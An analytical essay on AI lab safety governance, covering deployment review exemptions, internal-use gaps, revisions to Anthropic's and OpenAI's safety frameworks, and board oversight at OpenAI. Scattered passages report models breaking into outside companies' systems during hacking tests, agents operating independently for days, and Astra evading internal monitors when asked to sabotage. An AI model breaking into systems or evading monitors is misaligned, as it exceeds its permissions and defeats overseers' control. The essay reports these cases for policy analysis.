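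When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he misled people in business, he replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to DW, the German broadcaster. That general defence doesn't address what he told Murati about the DSB. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't establish whose account of the DSB was right.

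It is unclear whether the DSB eventually reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. If it did, Murati's call to Kwon may have prevented a bypass. If it didn't, critics would still have to show that the model fell within the DSB's scope, which depends on the capability thresholds.

A lawyer can reasonably advise on whether a review is required. Two companies had set up the DSB together, so whether their arrangement covered a particular model depended partly on what they had agreed. But answering that question doesn't address whether the model might be dangerous. Telling colleagues that "legal says it's fine" can easily give the impression that the lawyer has answered both questions.

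Murati also heard about the exemption second-hand, from a chief executive whose word many employees would have accepted. She was senior enough to call the general counsel and compare their accounts. When asked about his own reliance on what others had told him, Sutskever testified that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". A lab can make that investigation unnecessary by requiring the lawyer to write directly to the reviewers with both the question and the answer.

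### Changes that look too small to matter

OpenAI expected only minor changes from the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. A single update can have a larger effect than expected, but a lab can also go wrong when every update really is small.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon (a researcher, not OpenAI's lawyer) and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January. Throughout February, engineers train it further every day, connect it to new tools and change how staff use it. By March its abilities may be substantially different, but the company has disclosed nothing new because no individual change was large enough by its own criteria.

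Suppose each change raises a model's success rate at some dangerous task by 2% of its current value. A reviewer who compares each version with the one before it will see only a 2% increase each time. After 40 changes, though, the rate has grown by a factor of 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.2, so a model that succeeded 10% of the time now succeeds 22% of the time. If the reviewer compares each version with the last one that had a full review, and orders a new review when the rate has risen by a tenth, the fifth change triggers it. The lab would hold eight reviews over the 40 changes.

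It is hard to tell from tests whether a review is required. Testers need thousands of runs of each version to tell a success rate of 10% from one of 11%, and they also have to be testing for the right danger. A simple backstop would be sensible too, such as a review after every ten changes or every two months, whatever the tests show.

A system can also become more dangerous while the model stays the same, for example if someone connects it to the company's email or lets it run for a day instead of an hour. Kwon and Casper note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use among the reasons for a developer to update its report on a model. But the developer still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model was safe.

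Copies cause a similar problem. Teams inside a company may adapt one assessed system for several purposes, and each copy then develops separately. If an approval covers "the model", every team can claim that it applies to their copy. The approval should therefore name one version, its tools and its permitted use.

### Models that are not for release

The largest exemption covers models that the company has no plans to sell. Stix and colleagues expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and thought some might never be released. Companies have a strong incentive to keep a model internal if it can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Such a model helps its owner build the next one sooner, and selling access would help competitors as well. A review required only before release would then not cover the models that most need it.

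Approval of the public version of a model doesn't cover the internal one, because the two can differ a lot. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Some employees can rewrite its instructions, so one of them could make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt. A mistake can also carry over into later products if the internal model helps design them.

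*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also suggests that the evaluations labs publish may not represent how the labs have used the models. Chan calls missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but doesn't identify a case, so his remarks are more an informed opinion about the industry than evidence about any one lab.

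The companies' own admissions are firmer evidence. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026 Anthropic made a similar admission about tests in which Claude models broke into three companies' systems. Those Claude models lacked the safety monitoring and classifiers (filters for dangerous requests or answers) that the public versions have.

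The break-ins at outside companies are evidence that a model can harm outsiders before it has customers. Both cases involved tests of hacking ability, where there are good reasons to turn safeguards off, so they don't show that everyday internal use is dangerous.

Stix and colleagues proposed several measures besides the dedicated team and oversight board:

- Companies would extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test a model beforehand for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.
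- A written policy would determine which staff may use the model and for what, with wider access for those whose work requires it.
- Before internal use began, the company would write a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with cleared staff and government agencies.
- Companies and governments would agree on emergency plans in case these measures failed.

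The proposals draw partly on rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. The group found that these rules commonly require organisations to assess risks and limit internal access and use. The comparison supports reviewing a product before it goes on sale. It is less helpful for deciding how often to repeat the review, because an AI model, unlike a pesticide, can gain new capabilities while it is still in the laboratory.

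Kwon and Casper point out that requiring a review before internal use is difficult because that use may have no clear beginning. For example, five researchers might try a model, then their team might adopt it, and two months later much of the company might depend on it. Without a launch announcement, nobody would know when to write the system card.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper, who later examined laws and proposals from 2025, are less reassured because the important boundaries are either undefined or untested. Company rules can be just as vague.

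| Rule | When it covers internal use | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | When an internal agent substantially advances what AI can do | How large an advance has to be |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably when a company puts a system into service "for own use" | Whether courts will agree, and which later changes are material |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | When a developer is deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company | What "extensively" means |
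| The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers may have to hand over materials on request, but "deploy" covers only use outside their custody | How officials would learn of a model that never leaves |

"Extensively" could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the model's connections to other systems or how much staff rely on its answers. Even a company that wants to comply has to guess which measure applies, and a company that wants to avoid a review can choose whichever gives the lowest result.

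A lab can solve much of this by building the review requirement into its permission system. The software that gives staff access to a model could limit it to, say, 25 people until a reviewer signs an approval. It could also require a signature before the model gets write access to shared code, permission to start training runs or a connection to the open internet. Each of these steps happens on a definite date, even if use of the model grows gradually. The review would also come before most of the staff had started using the model, which neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor its published risk analysis guarantees. Staff could still share an account or make their own copy of the model, so the company would need to check its logs for both.

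It is fair to object that requiring reviews could burden research. Kwon and Casper themselves warn that regulators could burden legitimate research if they draw the line badly. A lab may train many experimental models in a month and discard most of them within days, so writing a system card for each would be wasteful. The lab could exempt any model that has few users, runs in isolation and can't change anything outside its own workspace. The exemption should end automatically when any of those conditions stops being true, so that it doesn't depend on someone noticing that the experiment has become a tool.

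### Who should decide what counts

A lab can write a fixed list of changes that require a review. Even a new employee can apply it, and an auditor can later check whether they did. A list is also hard to dispute. If OpenAI and Microsoft had listed "any new model version offered to customers" and "any use by people outside the two companies", a remark about the lawyers' opinion would not have mattered, and the test in India would clearly have needed approval.

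A list of what requires review covers only what its writers thought of, and people can avoid review by staying just below its thresholds. The list is failing if tests need review at 10,000 users and the company runs several with 9,900, if people start splitting projects into pieces too small to count, or if incidents keep coming from kinds of change that are not on the list.

The product team could decide instead. It knows what it has changed and can answer in minutes. This works well for the great majority of changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. But the team has a deadline, and its members may not recognize dangers outside their own field. One warning sign is that the team exempts a larger share of changes as launch dates approach. Another is that its written reasons for exemptions become identical. If reviewers are learning about launches from public announcements,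 the arrangement has already failed.

Safety reviewers know more about the dangers than product teams do and have no launch to protect. Sorting the changes also takes fairly little time. If a lab makes 200 changes a month and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the total is 50 hours, or a little over a week of one person's time. But reviewers are biased toward caution, because people blame them for missed dangers and seldom for delays. They may send nearly everything for a full review, until a backlog builds up and each review becomes shallower. A less obvious sign of failure is that product teams ask fewer questions, perhaps because they have found it quicker not to ask.

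A mixture would probably work best. The list would settle the clear cases, the reviewers would decide the rest, and the product team could propose an exemption but not grant one. OpenAI's framework already gives its Safety Advisory Group the final say in doubtful cases, but someone first has to refer the case to the group. Allowing any employee to refer a change would help, as would a log of exemptions that every reviewer can read.

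A log entry needs only a few lines identifying the version, the permitted use, the reason for the exemption, the person who granted it and the date it expires. If the reason is a legal opinion, the lawyer should sign the entry. If a partner has reviewed the product, the lab should attach the partner's report. Urgent repairs need a quicker process, and restoring a version that reviewers have already approved should usually count as an urgent repair. For example, OpenAI could not sensibly have kept the sycophantic version of GPT-4o running while it waited for permission to restore the previous one.

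Reviewers should also pick some exemptions at random each quarter and examine them properly. If 5% of exemptions are mistakes, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Random selection also gives product teams a reason to take care over every entry, because they can't predict which ones a reviewer will open.

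## Changing the written rules as a decision approaches

A product team that wants to avoid a review has to claim an exemption, but executives can change the rule itself. If a lab loosens a safety requirement on Monday and on Friday releases a model that meets only the looser version, it has complied with its own policy and bypassed no required step. To judge the change, an auditor has to ask why the lab made it and whether the lab would have made it without the release.

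A lab can also keep a policy's wording but interpret it differently. This is harder to detect because it produces no new version of the policy.

Four dates help in judging either kind of change: when the lab learned that the rule might constrain its decision, when it changed the text, when it told staff and the public, and when it made the decision. Outsiders rarely know the decision date and use the release date instead, though the lab may have decided weeks earlier.

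| Change | Need known | Text changed | Public told | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows a security standard | February 2025, as a possibility | 14 May 2025 | By the release | 22 May 2025 |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | By 10 February 2026, at least in part | 24 February 2026 | By the same day | No single model |
| OpenAI reads a condition into a safeguard rule | Outside readers saw some doubt in April 2025 | Not changed | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
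| OpenAI sets safeguards for "Critical" models | April 2025 | Not by early December 2026 | 7 August to 1 September 2026, in posts | 3 September 2026 |

### Anthropic's security standard

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. At first, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable government. On 14 May, version 2.2 of the policy extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

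Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to allow this than theft of the model's weights, which few employees could carry out anyway. For automated AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

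The argument about weapons is only partly reassuring. Few people could steal the weights, but one employee who published them could give a very large number of people an unguarded model.

The timing is also awkward because Anthropic had almost three months to discuss insiders before it changed the text. It wrote that when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February, it had already acknowledged that near-future models might need ASL-3. The policy also required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the company reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May and did not yet meet the older standard, the amendment ended a breach that had already begun. To determine whether this happened, an auditor would need the date of that finding and a record of Anthropic's security at the time.

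In its defence, Anthropic says it chose to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 without being sure the model needed it. A company wanting the easiest option could have argued for the lower level.

Anthropic had dropped another promise seven weeks earlier. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.1 of its policy, dated 31 March 2025, removed the general commitment to define each level's tests in advance, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. The new version did add some higher thresholds, so Anthropic still had something to measure Opus 4 against. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's page of policy versions did not highlight the change. After publication, the article added that a PDF linked from the page discussed it, so Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in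 a place where most readers might miss it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's older policy contained a stronger commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

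Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

It is generally better to rewrite a rule before a crisis than during one, but Anthropic's old rules were already becoming harder to apply when it rewrote them. On 10 February, the company had written that it was increasingly difficult to be confident that its models fell short of AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. The new policy keeps some of this work in its regular Risk Reports.

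A conditional promise to delay also remains in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also applies if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case. Neither condition holds if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic may still choose to wait, as it did with a training run in November 2026, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

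Small clarifications can matter too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the overall rate of progress. It said this did not significantly change the policy, but that threshold is probably harder for a model to reach, because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' productivity. The company did at least publish the clarification as an amendment and give its reasons.

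### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

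The argument for the clause is that a strict safeguard achieves little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. The public acknowledgement prevents OpenAI from using the clause quietly. But OpenAI would be comparing itself with the developer that has cut corners, so one careless company can lower what OpenAI requires of itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The only limit would be its own judgement about overall risk. The clause does not require the board to approve that judgement, whereas Anthropic's policy requires board approval when a similar argument plays a major role.

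In its ordinary review, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework does not require a separate public acknowledgement, so a rival's conduct could influence an approval without OpenAI invoking the clause. When OpenAI explained its release of Astra, it relied on its own safeguards and did not cite a competitor.

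### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described it as the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more guarded in its safety report, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but would treat it as if it did.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that a High rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to catch a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers or hides what it can do. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

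The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The column beside it describes the dangers, including that a model might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI treated that phrase as a condition on the safeguards. Since it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it concluded that the framework did not require the misalignment protections.

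The wording favours the critics, though not conclusively. If OpenAI had meant to limit the safeguard, the obvious place to put the condition was beside it. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because a second table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. It was written without a particular release in mind, so it is useful evidence that the text was somewhat unclear and that the stricter reading was the more natural one.

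The safeguard also takes effect when a model is used at large scale inside OpenAI, not when it is released publicly. To prove a breach, the Midas Project would have to show how widely staff were using the model, as well as that its reading of the wording is correct.

OpenAI's reading also depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure. It relied instead on substitute tests and the opinions of internal experts, including the SAG. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Without a definitive test, OpenAI assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It was more cautious about hacking, where it assumed that the model was highly capable even without proof.

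OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said it had clarified its intent in the safety report, and was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. His complaint about timing is fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because OpenAI published the clarification with the model, so nobody had a chance to dispute it beforehand. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the alleged violation.

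The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a lack of autonomy could not excuse missing safeguards this time because the models involved had reportedly worked independently for days. Johnston and other critics also thought the models had reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical was open to dispute because it refers to finding flaws "of all severity levels".

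OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, but it did not mention a rating for the other, unreleased model. It later called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implied that the unreleased model had not received that rating.

### Astra and the unwritten Critical standard

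In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Sixteen months later, Astra was approaching that level and OpenAI had not updated the framework.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, arguing that further development could continue safely under them. Its framework requires a broader halt for a Critical model. OpenAI's best defence is that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, but was only unable to rule it out. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had publicly described its safeguards. But under this defence, a company could delay a halt by taking longer to reach a conclusion. OpenAI had also treated doubt as sufficient grounds for rating GPT-5.3-Codex High.

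OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the new protections included stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra broke fewer safety restrictions in other tests. That judgment may well be right, but OpenAI had no published Critical standard that stated in advance how reliable the monitors had to be, so it decided what was good enough after it had the results.

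OpenAI's explanation for the rewrite is reasonable. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates from 2023, when OpenAI could only imagine models at this level. Meanwhile, OpenAI has announced new requirements in posts. In November it described training models in environments without internet access and stopping automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞. For internal deployment, OpenAI now describes alignment tests and close monitoring, roughly the kind of protection the Midas Project found missing in February.

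Most of these changes make the process stricter, but they also make the rules harder to know. By December, a reader had to consult the 2025 framework, the May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* and at least five posts published between August and November to know them all. It is unclear who has to approve a requirement announced in a post, or whether OpenAI could drop one without amending anything. In September OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework "to codify these practices", which should help.

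The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them to, then keep the rules loosely connected to daily work so that neither disrupts the other. Their theory doesn't fit Anthropic's 2025 amendment very well. If Anthropic's security standard had been only for show, the company could have ignored it instead of inviting criticism by narrowing it days before a release. The theory fits OpenAI's 2026 practice better, since the framework stayed the same while the working rules moved elsewhere. But Meyer and Rowan were mostly concerned with practice that falls short of the rules, and several of OpenAI's new safeguards exceed the written ones.

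### Why rules need to change

The first safety frameworks were largely guesses about models that did not yet exist, and some of Anthropic's guesses proved wrong. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, the company reported that it had several times failed to meet the policy's exact terms. It had finished one set of tests three days late because staff were trying to get better performance out of the model. It concluded that testing every three months led to rushed tests, so it extended the interval to six months. The policy had also called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models being tested and the danger threshold, but the company found that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence.

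If a lab could never change rules like these, it would have to break the rules or waste its testers' time. Anthropic admitted the failures and changed the text, and readers learned more from both steps together than they would have from either alone. An amendment can also add protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new set of capability levels to its framework in April 2026, and the same month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

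The objection to loosening a rule just before it applies is that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Suppose a rule has no effect on a lab's first nine releases but would delay the tenth by six weeks. If the lab loosens the rule before the tenth, it can truthfully report that it followed its policy every time, even though the rule never changed a decision. A perfect compliance record therefore means little without a list of the amendments. Loosening the rule also affects rivals, because a company considering a pause that would hurt its business needs to believe that others will keep similar promises.

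SB 53 does not remove this problem. Johnston said that the law requires a company, at minimum, to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. Such a law discourages quiet breaches, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less and to amend their plans early.

### Judging an amendment

These cases suggest five tests of whether an amendment is fair. The tests matter mainly for amendments that loosen a rule, since a lab should be free to tighten one immediately.

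The notice period for a rule change should be longer than the delay the lab would avoid by making the change. If the safeguards a rule requires would take six weeks to build, a 60-day notice period makes it quicker to build them than to amend the rule. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. If a rule turns out to be dangerous in an emergency, the board could suspend it for a few days and publish the reason.

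When a lab changes a rule, it should explain what it has learned since it wrote the rule. Anthropic's case for less frequent testing drew on a year of experience. Its case for excluding more insiders from its security standard rested mostly on how many employees could steal weights and how a weapons threat would arise, which it could have considered when it wrote the standard. Readers also need to see every change, including those the lab considers unimportant. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog in OpenAI's 2025 version was incomplete. A marked-up comparison of the full texts shows every change, and Anthropic publishes one for most of its recent versions. When a lab releases versions in quick succession, as Anthropic did with four between February and May 2026, it should also provide a comparison with a much older version so that readers can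 see the total change.

The people who approve an amendment should not be the ones who need it for a launch. Anthropic meets this standard because its board must approve changes. At OpenAI, leadership approves both releases and changes to the framework, so the same people can loosen a requirement and then benefit from the change.

When a lab changes a rule, the old rule should still apply to any model whose pre-release testing has begun. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the older security standard. If Anthropic thought that standard made no sense for the model, it could have released the model anyway, reported the breach and explained it. That would be embarrassing, but outsiders would know exactly which protection was missing, and labs would have a reason to fix bad rules early.

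Employees should see a draft amendment in time to comment, and their written objections should go to the board with it. A channel for reporting violations is not enough. Anthropic expanded its channel in early 2026 and added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations, but an unwise amendment isn't a violation if it was properly approved.

The same tests can apply to a new interpretation of an old rule if the lab keeps a public list of its interpretations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is already responsible for judgement calls about what the company's policy means. A lab could require such an officer to publish each interpretation before anyone relies on it for a release, and could treat any interpretation that loosens a requirement as an amendment. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to settle the meaning of "in conjunction with" before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready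 to launch.

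## Keeping the board informed

Several protections against changing a rule for convenience depend on the board, which must approve the change or read the objections to it. Directors can judge the change properly only if they know which release it would help.

A board has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and at OpenAI a committee of directors can halt a release. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, also lets a director examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. But directors have to know that a record exists before they can ask for it. Most of them serve part-time alongside other jobs and learn about the company mainly from papers that its managers write.

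Boards also meet too rarely to catch much by themselves. In 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems 46 days after they were first seen on their message board. A board of directors that meets every three months has only about an even chance of meeting in a given 46-day period, and somebody would still have to put the sighting on the agenda.

### How directors find things out

| Route | What directors can learn | How it fails |
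|---|---|---|
| Management's reports | Most of what the company is doing, in a form they have time to read | The people whose decisions the board judges choose what to include |
| Direct contact with safety staff | Doubts and disagreements that a summary leaves out | Staff may fear for their jobs, or know only their own project |
| The board's own advisers | Whether management's evidence holds up | Advisers need access, and someone has to tell them where to look |
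| Chance | Things that nobody meant to tell them | The news comes late and often from one side of a dispute |

Every board needs management's reports, because nobody else can describe the whole company. Other sources of information are mainly useful for checking those reports. Before November 2023, OpenAI's directors seem to have relied on management and on what they happened to learn elsewhere. For example, Sam Altman reportedly told them that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Helen Toner learned only later that it had approved just one.

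### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, who had been on the nonprofit's board since 2021, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had no advance notice: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were also on the board.

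Altman's defenders reply that nobody expected the launch to matter much. *The Atlantic* reported that people inside OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview". Andrew Mayne, who had worked at the company, pointed out that developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022.

This reply is fairly good if directors need to hear only about new capabilities, but weaker if they also need to hear about new users. A free chat page made the model available to people who would never have written a program to reach it, and about a million signed up within five days. OpenAI did not foresee that number, but it knew it was opening the model to the general public.

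How much the omission matters also depends on what management usually told the directors. Leaving out ChatGPT was odd if the board's papers that autumn covered other small product changes, but much less so if the board met a few times a year to discuss money and strategy. The agendas and minutes would settle this, as would any request from a director to hear about launches in advance.

Toner gave the launch as one of several examples. She also said that Altman had multiple times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. This is the more serious charge, because directors can learn about a launch from Twitter but might not discover that what they were told about safety processes was inaccurate.

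According to Toner, Altman could explain away each incident, and the four directors who dismissed him took years to conclude that they could not believe what he told them. A board that kept a dated list of statements it later found to be wrong would see such a pattern sooner. The list would also protect an honest chief executive, since it would show whether the errors were few or management had corrected them promptly.

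### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Toner testified that the directors' action began when Sutskever, a fellow director and then OpenAI's chief scientist, confided his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he had been thinking about them for about a year. He then wrote the long memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying". In his 2025 deposition, he said that the independent directors had asked him for the memo, and that he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

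This evidence reached the board partly by luck. Sutskever was a senior executive and a director, so he saw what managers saw and could take it to people with the power to act. However, much of his material came from Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that several senior leaders had privately shared grave concerns with the board, including that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer presented the phrase to Altman as McCauley's own accusation. Altman answered that he was not aware of it "in those words", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

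On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever also signed the letter. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

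Altman denies deceiving anyone. He testified that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings with the board.

### Holding the board to the same standard

The directors complained that Altman made important decisions without telling people who had a part in them. They then did much the same when they removed him. They told Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, the night before the announcement, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only shortly before it. Altman and Brockman, who were also directors, learned of the decision after the other four had made it.

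The secrecy beforehand is defensible, because a board that suspects its chief executive of hiding things can't safely give him a week's notice of its evidence. That reason doesn't justify the silence afterwards. OpenAI's staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details, and most chose the leader. The directors may have been protecting their sources or following legal advice. Even so, staff could have checked one example, a disputed approval by the Deployment Safety Board, against records, and sharing it probably wouldn't have exposed a colleague.

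Sutskever later said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The episode suggests that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use unless the board can explain its decision to the people who would have to carry on without him.

A new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting on a short timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. When Toner's podcast came out that May, Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, replied that the firm had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security.

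Taylor's statement and Toner's account conflict less than they seem to. Toner denied that an alarming technical advance had prompted the dismissal and attributed it to a loss of trust, which WilmerHale also identified. But Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of internal safety protocols. Directors can be unable to rely on what they hear about how the company checks its products even if they have no complaint about any particular product. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't see how the firm dealt with the claim about safety oversight.

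### What the 2026 verdict left open

Several of these people testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, but the case did not settle whose account was right. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland found unanimously, after less than two hours, that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, KTVU reports. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

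That evidence concerned dates. The case ended before jurors could weigh the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they never reached the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman misled his directors, and no court has decided between the directors' sworn testimony and his sworn denials. Musk said he would appeal.

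### What OpenAI's directors can now demand

OpenAI's board has more formal power over safety than it had in 2023. In October 2025 the company restructured as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

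The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits. The California agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right goes further than the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which leaves decisions to the chief executive and lets the board reverse them.

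The contract is not public, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety and security decision. A release presumably counts, but it is less clear whether the committee's approval right covered the restart of the hacking tests on 7 July.

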